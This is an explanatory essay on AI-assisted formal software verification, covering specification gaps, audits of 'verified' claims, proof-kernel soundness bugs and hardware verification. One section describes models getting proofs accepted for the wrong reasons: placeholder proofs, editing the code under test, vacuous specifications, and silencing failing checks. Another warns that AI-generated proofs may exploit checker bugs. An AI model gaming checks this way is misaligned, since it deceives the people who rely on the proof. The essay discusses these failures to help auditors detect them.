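Suppose the building's manager asks a model for a keypad lock that "locks people out after five wrong codes". The model drafts a specification, then writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker such as Rocq or Lean either accepts the proof or rejects it with an error message, in which case the model tries again.

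The model may make things up at any of these stages. If it cites a lemma that doesn't exist or claims that a step follows when it doesn't, the checker rejects the proof and only time is lost. Kleppmann therefore argues that it hardly matters if a model hallucinates parts of a proof. CompCert similarly uses an unproved method to choose registers and then checks the result.

There is no similar check on the specification. The manager didn't say how a lockout ends, so the model may write a specification in which it ends after ten minutes. The program meets that specification and the proof is valid, but an intruder gets five guesses every ten minutes, or 720 a day, and can try all 10,000 four-digit codes in two weeks.

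This is less of a problem in mathematics, because mathematicians usually agree on the statement before anyone looks for a proof. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, but the theorem can be stated in one: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader can check that line and the definitions it uses, and rely on the computer to check the proof. People who want a program verified rarely start with a specification that is so short and already agreed on.

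### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Many open-source projects already have something close to a specification: their fuzz tests. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test is a short program that passes each input to one function, called an entry point, so it records which function to call, how to prepare the call and what counts as a failure.

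Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports an experiment with Theorem, a verification company. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into theorems, replacing "none of the inputs we tried causes a failure" with "no input under 64 MB causes a failure". The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

The theorems are about compiled programs for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude proved them for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. It wrote about 180 million lines of proof, which Rocq checked. A typical proof has around 600,000 lines, three times as many as the original seL4 proof, though it establishes much less. People need to review the 239 theorems but not the proofs, which are too long for anyone to review.

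Claude also found hundreds of bugs, repaired the code and proved the repaired versions. Years of fuzzing had missed some of the bugs. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers tend to use small inputs because they run faster, so they were unlikely to find it. In another library, a counter could drop below its minimum during decompression, causing a write outside the permitted memory. The mistake is much like the one in the lock, whose counter fails at its maximum.

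The guarantees cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. All the programs run on a single thread in a modelled version of Linux, so the proofs can't exclude timing errors like the one between the two locks that share a counter. The theorems also don't cover the versions of these libraries compiled for Arm or x86 processors, which most phones and servers use, because those are different programs. The repairs to the source code help users of every version. The software underneath a proved program can fail too. For example, kirancodes found such a failure by fuzzing a verified compression library (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

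"Does not crash" is also unusually easy to choose as a property, because it means nearly the same thing for every program. It does not require correct output, so a decoder that turns every photograph upside down could satisfy it.

### Finding the rule and finding the bug

A *logic bug* breaks a rule that is particular to one program, such as the lockout rule, and often causes no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the test used 21 known bugs, most of them in the database SQLite and the image library image-png. The model received the code from before the repair and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It got credit for a bug if one of its inputs produced different results in the old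 and repaired versions.

In one set of trials, the model had only the code. In the other, the researchers also told it the rule that the bug breaks. These are the numbers of bugs that Claude Mythos 5 found in three runs:

| Method | Rule not given | Rule given |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to prove the code correct, informally | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
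| Symbolic execution, which uses a solver to find inputs that reach a given point in the program | 0 | 2 |

(In the symbolic execution trials with the rule given, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two.)

An informal proof is an argument in ordinary language that no proof checker has verified. Trying to write one can expose a bug because the argument fails where the code breaks the rule. When Claude knew the rule, this method exposed the bug every time. Without the rule, it missed 13 of the 21 bugs, which suggests that working out what code is supposed to do is harder than reasoning about whether it does it. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because naming the broken rule also tells the model where to look, and a real program has hundreds of rules, most of which hold.

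Newer models may have seen some of these bugs in training, which may have raised the scores. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten disclosed through 2024, and at most one of the later ones. Earlier exposure to the bugs doesn't explain why the rule made such a difference, since both tests used the same model.

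Models are also getting better at guessing the rule. With only the code to review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, they found zero, one and five, respectively.

Sometimes code doesn't contain enough information to determine what rule it should follow. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, had Claude infer properties of over 100 Python packages and test them on generated inputs. Of 50 bug reports they picked for review, 56% were valid. In one package, a function could return negative samples from a distribution that has only positive values, and the maintainers accepted a fix. But Claude also reported that a function for finding the date of Easter didn't always return a Sunday. Its maintainers replied that this was intended, because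 of a difference between calendars. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

### Scoring the specifications that models write

A verifier's approval is a poor measure of a specification's quality. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for 782 short Java methods from six language models and two older tools, and ran each one through a verifier. The verifier accepted 14,936 specifications, but 22.7% of those had no postcondition, so they placed no requirements on the method's result.

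One accepted specification was for a method that changes uppercase letters to lowercase, and vice versa, and leaves other characters alone. It required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a program that turns "a" into "Q" would meet it. It did not restrict what happens to uppercase letters, and its precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

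Misu and colleagues therefore tested the specifications on examples. A good specification should accept the results that the method actually produces and reject altered ones. Only 35.6% of the specifications that the verifier accepted did both in most cases. Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest verifier pass rate, at 94.2% of the methods in the smaller of two benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for the best language model set-up. Houdini fills in templates and deletes every statement that the verifier refutes, so its specifications often pass but tend to be uninformative.

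Most of the models in that comparison were old by 2026, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 on 350 tasks in Lean, with four set-ups. Depending on the set-up and the set of tasks, between 69% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well formed, though a well-formed specification can still be wrong.

Nair and colleagues also wrote a specification by hand to show what tests of the output can miss. Its postcondition accepted every correct result in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition accepted none of the required inputs. Any program meets such a specification vacuously. This handwritten example doesn't show how often models make the same mistake, but the letter-swapping specification shows that models make milder versions of it.

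In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores. They asked six models, the newest from late 2025, to write Rocq specifications for 164 small programming problems. To pass, a specification had to come with proofs that it accepts every correct example, about 750 per problem. It failed if a model could prove that it accepts any of ten incorrect examples. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 28%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lowest, at 1.2%.

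These scores partly measure how well models prove things. When Gemini tried to prove the correct examples for specifications that experts had written, it proved them all for only 50 of the 164 problems, or 30%. A perfect specification could easily fail this test, so probably well over 28% of Gemini's specifications were good.

Having a second model review the specifications doesn't help much. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of Verus specifications in which models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Scoring specifications against concrete examples seems more useful. When Misu and colleagues gave coding agents such scores as feedback, the agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests the agents had not seen.

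### Proofs that pass for the wrong reason

If the goal is to make the checker accept a proof, proving the right theorem is only one way to reach it. Some of the others are easy to catch:

- *Placeholder proofs.* Proof assistants let people skip a step and come back to it later, by writing "sorry" in Lean or "Admitted" in Rocq. A file with such a gap can still compile, with a warning at most. A script can search for these words.
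- *Changed code.* In the Java study, 5.6% of the accepted specifications came with code that the model had altered, for instance by renaming a class or editing the method itself. The rate was 11.3% for one prompting system and 0.1% for another, so it depends heavily on the set-up. Comparing the file with the original reveals any change.

Weak properties are harder to detect. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim became vacuously true and therefore provable. The translation seems to include every word of the original, and a reader has to notice the type of x to see the error. Planting faults in the program, as with the sorting mutants, can expose a property like this.

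A proof can also be about the wrong program. An engineer at Anthropic had Claude describe one of the company's products in Lean and TLA+, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. This is a good way to find bugs, but the proofs are about Claude's description, which may leave out an error path that the code has. When researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol, it returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

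To close this gap, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code mechanically, by fixed rules that someone can prove correct or at least test. An easier check is to run the program and the model on the same inputs and compare the results. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, first proved a property of a model of its balance checks, and later proved that the C++ function behaves the same way as the model.

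### Asking the user

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. If a model picks the wrong meaning, a proof can't reveal the mistake, because only the user knows which one was intended.

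Few users can read a formal specification, but most can judge an example. A system called TiCoder uses a language model to write several candidate programs, then looks for inputs that give different outputs. If a user wants a program that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might show the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2. If the user says this output is wrong, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it.

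For the lock, TiCoder might prompt the manager to say whether a valid code should open the door ten minutes after five wrong ones. It would do so only if some candidate programs end the lockout after ten minutes and others don't. If the model builds the same assumption into every candidate, the programs all behave the same way on that point, and TiCoder won't prompt the manager about it.

An example establishes the correct behaviour for only one case. A specification must generalise from examples to every input, and the Java study's scores show how easily models write one that covers too little.

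### Keeping proofs working

A finished proof needs upkeep even if the code never changes. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives an example from AdaCore, a company that develops SPARK. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved some code for moving data between memory buffers. The code was still correct, but the newest version of the prover used different heuristics and could not prove it.

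Ochem knew the job meant running the prover, finding the checks that failed, allowing more time and adding hints where necessary. That would have taken several days, which was hard to justify for code that already worked. In 2026 Ochem gave the job to an AI agent, along with the code, the tools and an old blog post about the original proof. After a short discussion of strategy, the agent started work.

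Ochem credits SPARK for making this approach effective, because the specification and much of the reasoning behind the proof were already in the code. Repairs like this suit AI systems well because a person has already settled the specification and the prover rejects bad attempts. The team mainly has to confirm that the agent changed only hints, since an agent could, for example, silence a failing check with the SPARK command that makes the prover accept a statement without proof.

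A proof is harder to maintain when the program gains new features, as the seL4 team found. AI agents can do most of the proof repair, but if a new feature changes what the program should do, someone also has to revise the specification.

### Will verification become routine?

Kleppmann expects AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream because proofs will become cheap and people can't review all the code that AI writes. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Clark Barrett of Stanford, who co-founded a verification startup, thinks the methods behind AI's recent results in mathematics will also work for software. Verification takes experts years, and startups like Barrett's hope to do it in hours or days.

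Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, agree that proofs are getting easier to produce. They think the hard part is now specification and modelling. Before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several threads is correct, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether memory can run out and which operations happen in a single step, because a prover can't make these choices. Kleppmann also expects defining the specification to become the main challenge, so the two sides disagree less about the facts than about how much will change.

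That depends on where the specification comes from. If the property is the same for every program, such as not crashing, or if existing tests describe it, AI systems can already produce proofs for a hundred libraries at a time. A specification can also come from another program. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that, for any piece of Rocq code, generates the theorem that a correct translation into Lean must satisfy. The same approach would suit rewriting a program to run faster without changing its results. For work of this kind, Kleppmann's prediction looks right, although the cost of the proofs still matters. Anthropic expects that cost to fall as models improve and reuse earlier proofs.

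Nobody can derive the lockout rule, or most of what makes one product different from another, from a fuzz test or an older program. People have to choose these properties, and the work can be useful long before there is any code to verify. When Category Labs began to verify Monad's balance checks, it had only a document describing the design. It chose to prove a property about whether accounts can cover their fees, and within a few weeks the attempt exposed a bug in the design.

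## Judging a claim that a system is verified

Suppose a supplier offers the building's manager a lock with "formally verified" on the box. The phrase could mean that the whole program meets a full specification, that one function never reads outside a list, or that somebody once checked a model of the design. An auditor can find out which by working through six steps:

1. *Read the theorem.* Ignore the press release and ask for the formal statement, with every definition it uses. Someone who didn't write it should put it into plain words.
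2. *List its assumptions.* These include preconditions, such as a limit on the size of the input, and whatever the proof takes for granted about the compiler, the hardware and the people who use the lock.
3. *Mark what it covers.* Start from a list of all the parts that ship, and mark the ones the theorem is about.
4. *Check the axioms.* An axiom is a statement that a proof uses without proving it. Proof assistants can list every axiom behind a theorem.
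5. *Rerun the proof.* Build it from its source and check it with a second checker that other people wrote.
6. *Test the boundary.* The unmarked parts need ordinary testing, above all where they exchange data with the proved code.

The assumptions, the proof checker and the unproved parts that the proved code relies on make up the trusted base.

Suppliers and auditors may disagree about what counts as verified. In February 2026, CE Labs, which develops the cryptographic library libcrux, wrote that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), which was in a dispute with CE Labs, replied that it had found three, two of them in the mathematical specification. A customer has reason to care about bugs in both the code and the specification.

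### The theorem about lean-zip

zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with little human guidance. According to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it and then proved theorems about it. kirancodes sums up the public claim for the result, lean-zip, as "verified as correct end to end".

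The main theorem is narrower. For any data d of fewer than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GB) and any compression level k,

decompress(compress(d, k)) = d

So anyone who compresses data with lean-zip and then decompresses it gets the same data back. That is what people most want from a compression library, but the theorem leaves several things open:

- It doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller. Two functions that both return their input unchanged satisfy it.
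- It covers decompression only for data that lean-zip itself compressed. Most files come from other programs, and some are damaged or malicious. For compatibility with zlib, de Moura relies on the test suite, which can't cover every file.
- It sets no limit on time or memory.

De Moura says the 1 GB limit was a by-product of how Claude built the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. Slides from Lean (2026) show that by June the caller could choose a limit m, and the theorem covered all data of up to m bytes. The theorem still doesn't require the program to stop at m bytes when a malicious file expands to more than that.

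### What 105 million runs found

kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend, after removing all theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be proved. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, 105,823,818 runs in all, and wrote 48 attack files based on known weaknesses in zlib.

| Part of the program | What supported it | What the agent found |
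|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | theorems and tests | no memory errors |
| Parser that reads ZIP archives | no theorems | a crash |
| Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program | ordinary testing | an overflow |

Both faults involve the compressed-data size recorded in a ZIP archive, which the parser passes to the runtime without comparing it with the actual size of the file. If the recorded size is several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and stops. If it is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime adds 24 bytes for a header, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program reads the file into a 23-byte block. A 156-byte archive is enough to cause this.

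The overflow is the same mistake as the one in binary search, but it is in a function that every Lean program with byte arrays uses. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof assumes the runtime is correct. A size check in the parser, like the one in the ordinary unzip program, would have kept such archives from triggering either fault.

The clean result for the proved code is impressive, but the round-trip theorem explains only part of it. The fuzzers tested for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system rules out most memory errors in any Lean program, proved or not.

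### Bugs around the proved code

Other verified systems have failed in similar places. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs.

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | a check in a Chapar client repeated the condition it depended on, so it always passed |
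| Verification tools | 3 | two of the bugs could make a tool accept incorrect programs |
| Connecting code | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature systems without proofs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved parts, had no bugs in its connecting code.

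The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered server still passed verification. If a bank used such a server, a payment could go through twice when a client resent it after a lost reply. The developers replied that they had known about this and that their specification didn't cover it. Fonseca and colleagues still call it a bug because most applications expect each request to take effect once. An auditor can read the theorem to find out what it covers without deciding whether the omission is a bug.

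One of the 11 bugs classed under the connecting code actually occurred in a function that Coq had generated from proved code. When a recovering Verdi server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. With enough stack, it would have returned the right result, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed.

The connecting code in such systems is typically a few hundred lines, so testing it thoroughly takes little effort. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that, among other things, duplicates and reorders network packets, cuts disk writes short and simulates operating system errors. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

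The errors in CompCert fit the same pattern. kirancodes recalls that researchers tested the compiler with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and found bugs in its unproved front end but none in its proved optimisation passes. Monniaux and Boulmé report that some past bugs could produce incorrect code without any warning.

Monniaux and Boulmé also show how a running program can violate a property that was proved about it. Most of CompCert is written in Coq, and a tool translates it into OCaml and links it to handwritten OCaml code. In Coq, a function always gives the same result for the same argument, so it is easy to prove that two identical calls to a function f return equal values. But if f is an OCaml function that counts how often it runs, the two calls return different numbers when the program runs. CompCert assumes that its register allocator, among other functions, doesn't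 behave like this.

### How far to trust the proof checker

Lean and Rocq accept a finished proof only after a small program called the *kernel* has checked every step, which limits the damage that a mistake elsewhere in the software can do. De Moura says such a kernel is a few thousand lines long. A bug in the kernel can still let a false theorem pass.

Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that Coq has had about one such critical bug a year. One, in a fast evaluator attached to the kernel, let people prove a contradiction by using a type with more than 255 cases. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that anyone would accidentally exploit a bug like this and so get a wrong optimisation into CompCert.

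That is reassuring about people who want a valid proof. An AI system that learned by getting proofs past a checker may find bugs that nobody would hit by accident. Lean's reference manual therefore treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and recommends stronger checks for them:

- *List the axioms.* A complete Lean proof normally uses at most three standard ones. If "sorryAx" also appears, the proof has a gap. Any other axiom needs a reason.
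- *Replay the stored proof through the kernel.* This catches code that slipped a theorem in without having the kernel check it.
- *Compare the statement.* The auditor writes the theorem in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the supplier's proof in isolation, checks it with the official kernel, an outside one or both, and confirms that it proves the auditor's statement.

The comparison matters because a file can change what its symbols mean. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes proving that 1 + 1 = 3 in the proof assistant ACL2 by changing the meaning of "+".

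Axioms need care even when everyone is honest. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of an axiom that introduces a natural number less than 10. If someone types "less than 0" by mistake, the axiom is contradictory, because no natural number is less than 0, and every statement becomes provable.

An auditor who skips the axiom list can mistake an invalid proof for a valid one. In 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a proof only a few lines long. Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks beside it. The proof exploits a mismatch between two versions of a function that extracts a piece of a string. For a piece at an enormously high position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and accept the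 answer, which is called native evaluation. The proof could therefore show that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

The kernel was not at fault. The trick was visible in the axiom list, which included a fourth axiom stating that the compiled calculation was right. Proofs that use native evaluation add Lean's compiler to the trusted base, and outside checkers can't confirm them.

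A false proof from July 2026 was harder to catch. The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that had no gaps and passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. According to an explanation quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the official kernel failed to check one part of a definition, and nanoda checked that part but accepted it because of an unrelated bug.

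Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug could also get past comparator.

Using two kernels is still worthwhile, because the proof that both wrongly accepted had to exploit a separate bug in each. But the auditor needs current versions, since nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and should rerun old proofs whenever a kernel bug is found. The kernels also have to be independent. According to Lean's public test site for kernels, lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro derived from the official kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and it did share the official kernel's bug in this case. *Lean4Lean* reports that efforts to verify lean4lean have exposed a soundness bug.

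Dafny has no small kernel that checks a finished proof, so an auditor has to trust both the program that generates the verification conditions and the SMT solver.

### Proofs too long to read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. This 1859 conjecture is about where a function closely connected with the prime numbers equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls too much for any human to digest.

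The community's check was much like steps 1, 4 and 5 of the audit. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people rebuilt the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Several other kernels also accepted the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

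People still had to check that the proved statement was the Riemann hypothesis. This was easy because the statement exactly matched a definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The supplier of a lock usually writes both the statement and the proof, so the auditor has more to read. The lock also has a motor, a keypad and unproved code that need testing, and a theorem in pure mathematics has no such parts.

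### What the model leaves out

A proof about a program covers only what the underlying model of the machine can express. Most models describe values and outputs but not how long anything takes.

The lock described earlier takes longer to refuse a code when the first digit is right. If each further correct digit adds to the delay and the lock doesn't limit attempts, an intruder can find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 attempts instead of 10,000. A leak like this, through something other than the intended output, is called a *side channel*.

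De Moura describes the same danger in an encryption library that passes every test but contains a branch that depends on the secret key. To rule this out, engineers can use a model that records which branches a program takes and which memory addresses it uses. They then prove that any two runs with the same public input produce identical records, even if their keys differ. An ordinary postcondition can't express this, because it describes one run at a time. The proof should also cover the compiled program, since a compiler can introduce a branch that isn't in the source code.

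Even that model may leave out *speculative execution*. Processors save time by guessing which way a branch will go and carrying on before they know. Suppose a program reads a[i] only if i < n, where n is the length of the list. A proof can show that the program never reads beyond the end of the list, but a processor that guesses wrongly may briefly read beyond it before discarding the result. If the next instruction uses that value to choose another address to read, data from that address stays in the cache, the fast memory for recently used data. An attacker can then work out the value by measuring which addresses respond quickly. Some of the Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, work this way. The proof is still valid for its model, but it doesn't rule out these attacks because the model leaves out the processor's guessing.

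Hardware can also break the model's rules about memory. In a RowHammer attack, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Engineers can add such effects to the model, but *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that this makes the theorem much longer, and someone must review the extra text. An auditor should therefore ask which attacks the model includes and add the others to the list of assumptions.

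### The dispute over program proofs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs of programs can't provide the confidence their supporters promise. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they argued, by reading its proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using the result elsewhere, and they find mistakes in the process. They thought that nobody would do this with proofs about programs, which are long and dull, and that a "verified" result from a computer was no substitute. They added that for almost all theorems, nobody would ever produce a fully formal proof.

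Lamport replied to De Millo and colleagues that whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms is not decided by vote. Formal proofs have also become far more common than they expected. By June 2026, Mathlib contained more than 270,000 theorems. Readers don't have to check the steps of a formal proof, however dull those steps are, once a kernel has checked them.

But De Millo and colleagues were right about the parts that a kernel can't check. Confidence in a specification, a model or the kernel itself still comes from many people reading it, using it and trying to break it. Fonseca's team and IronFleet's developers had to argue about what the specification should promise, and people exposed the false Collatz proof after two kernels had accepted it.

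The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract object such as an algorithm, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a physical process behaves. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, protested in a letter that Fetzer had distorted the aims and practice of verification. Hoare had already acknowledged in his 1969 paper that confidence in a proved program is limited by "the reliability of the electronics".

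Fetzer's conclusion is correct. The verified seL4 kernel, for example, crashed when cache operations didn't work as the proof assumed. But the same objection applies to any engineering calculation. A bridge engineer can't prove how strong a steel beam is, so somebody tests samples of the steel, and the engineer then calculates what the bridge will carry. Arm similarly tests its processor specification against real designs. Those tests support the model, and a proof based on it can then cover inputs that nobody will ever test.

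## Chips, cloud services and cryptography

Chip makers, cloud providers and the owners of encryption libraries were among the first to pay for proofs, because their mistakes can cost far more than a proof. A chip maker may have to replace a faulty circuit in every customer's computer, and attackers can exploit a flaw in an access check or an encryption library before anyone repairs it. They also start with an exact description of what the system should do, which most software lacks. Arithmetic has definitions, encryption standards contain pseudocode, and cloud customers already write access policies in a formal language.

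### The Pentium division error

In 1994 a mathematician named Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got 1/824,633,702,441 wrong. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) says that Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. A week after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel agreed to replace the chips for everyone, and the replacements cost $475 million.

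The Pentium does long division in base 4, with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If a digit is slightly too high, the next one can be negative and correct it. The chip can therefore look up each digit in a table, using only the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor.

Let t be the remainder divided by the divisor. In each step the chip looks up a digit q in a table, and t becomes 4(t − q). If t is between −8/3 and 8/3 and q is within 2/3 of t, the new t is also between −8/3 and 8/3, so this range is an invariant. For t = 2.6, the correct digit is 2 and the next t is 2.4. But five of the table's 2,048 entries contained 0 instead of 2. With q = 0, the next t is 10.4, and no later digit can bring t back into range.

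Only about one random division in 9 billion reaches one of those entries, so random tests were unlikely to find them. Proving the invariant takes only a small calculation for each entry, but the proof must allow for the chip sometimes reading the entry below the intended one.

Intel said that a script had left out five entries while copying the table into the circuit. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes this, based on an examination of the chip under a microscope. Sixteen entries were missing, 11 of them harmless, and a wrong formula for the table's upper edge would leave out exactly those 16. A mathematical mistake is therefore the more convincing explanation.

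### Comparing two descriptions of a circuit

Engineers describe a chip by stating what each of its memory cells will contain after the next tick of the clock. People and tools then turn this description into an optimised network of logic gates. *Equivalence checking* proves that the description and the network behave identically.

Suppose a chip in the lock should open the door for a valid code (c) or the manager's card (m), but never during a lockout (l). The first description is (c ∧ ¬l) ∨ (m ∧ ¬l), and an engineer shortens it to (c ∨ m) ∧ ¬l to save gates. The checker feeds the same inputs to both and uses a SAT solver to search for a case where the outputs differ, but there is none. If the engineer had written c ∨ (m ∧ ¬l), the solver would have found that a valid code opens the door during a lockout.

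For a circuit with memory, the tool pairs the memory cells of the two descriptions and compares the logic that feeds each pair. If the cells in every pair start with the same value and the logic agrees, the cells still match after every clock tick.

Equivalence checking can't detect a mistake that both descriptions share. If Intel's explanation is right, comparing the intended table with the finished circuit would have exposed the Pentium error. But if the intended table was already wrong, the comparison would have found no difference, and engineers would have needed a proof that division using the table gives correct results.

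### Replacing tests with proofs at Intel

Intel has focused on arithmetic proofs since the Pentium error, according to slides by Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). At first, engineers mostly added them to a full programme of testing. This looked like a poor use of effort, according to *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, because thorough testing found most of the bugs and got the credit, while finding the few that remained took a great deal of proof work.

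Intel's engineers reported in 2009 that they had used formal verification to replace most testing of the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of the processor that does the calculations for more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. Their method, *symbolic simulation*, runs the circuit on variables instead of zeros and ones. Each wire then carries a formula, so a single run can cover all 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of two 80-bit inputs. Conventional simulation of the whole chip before manufacture ran at two or three clock cycles a second, about a billion times slower than the chip itself.

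The work took about 20 person-years, with a team perhaps slightly larger than a testing team would have been. Three bugs reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than from any other cluster, and whole-chip tests caught two more that the proofs had missed. Two of these five got through because engineers hadn't finished the relevant proofs. The other three involved wrong specifications. One of those was a gap in the satisfaction argument, since the cluster correctly followed its protocol for working with the memory cluster, but the protocol led to the wrong kind of error signal.

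Kaivola and colleagues also turned their assumptions about the rest of the chip into automatic checks that ran during whole-chip simulations, and many of the assumptions needed correcting. According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), comprehensive proofs for execution clusters had by then been standard in nearly all Core projects for two decades.

### Access policies as formulas

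Customers of Amazon Web Services write policies that state who may do what with their data. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into formulas. In their example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. For a person p who wants to read a file r, the policies become:

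- X: (p = student ∧ r = exam) ∨ (p = assistant ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))
- Y: r is in the folder ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ r = answers)

An SMT solver finds no request that X allows and Y refuses, so Y is at least as permissive as X. It finds many requests that Y allows and X refuses, such as a stranger's request to read the exam. Y makes the folder public, probably by accident.

Policies have no loops, so nobody has to supply invariants, and Zelkova answers 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds. Customers don't need to write a specification to find out whether their data is public, because that question is the same for everyone. If the solver runs out of time, Amazon treats the data as public and may block access to it. This is the safe choice, but a new solver version that is slower on some formulas could lock customers out of their own data.

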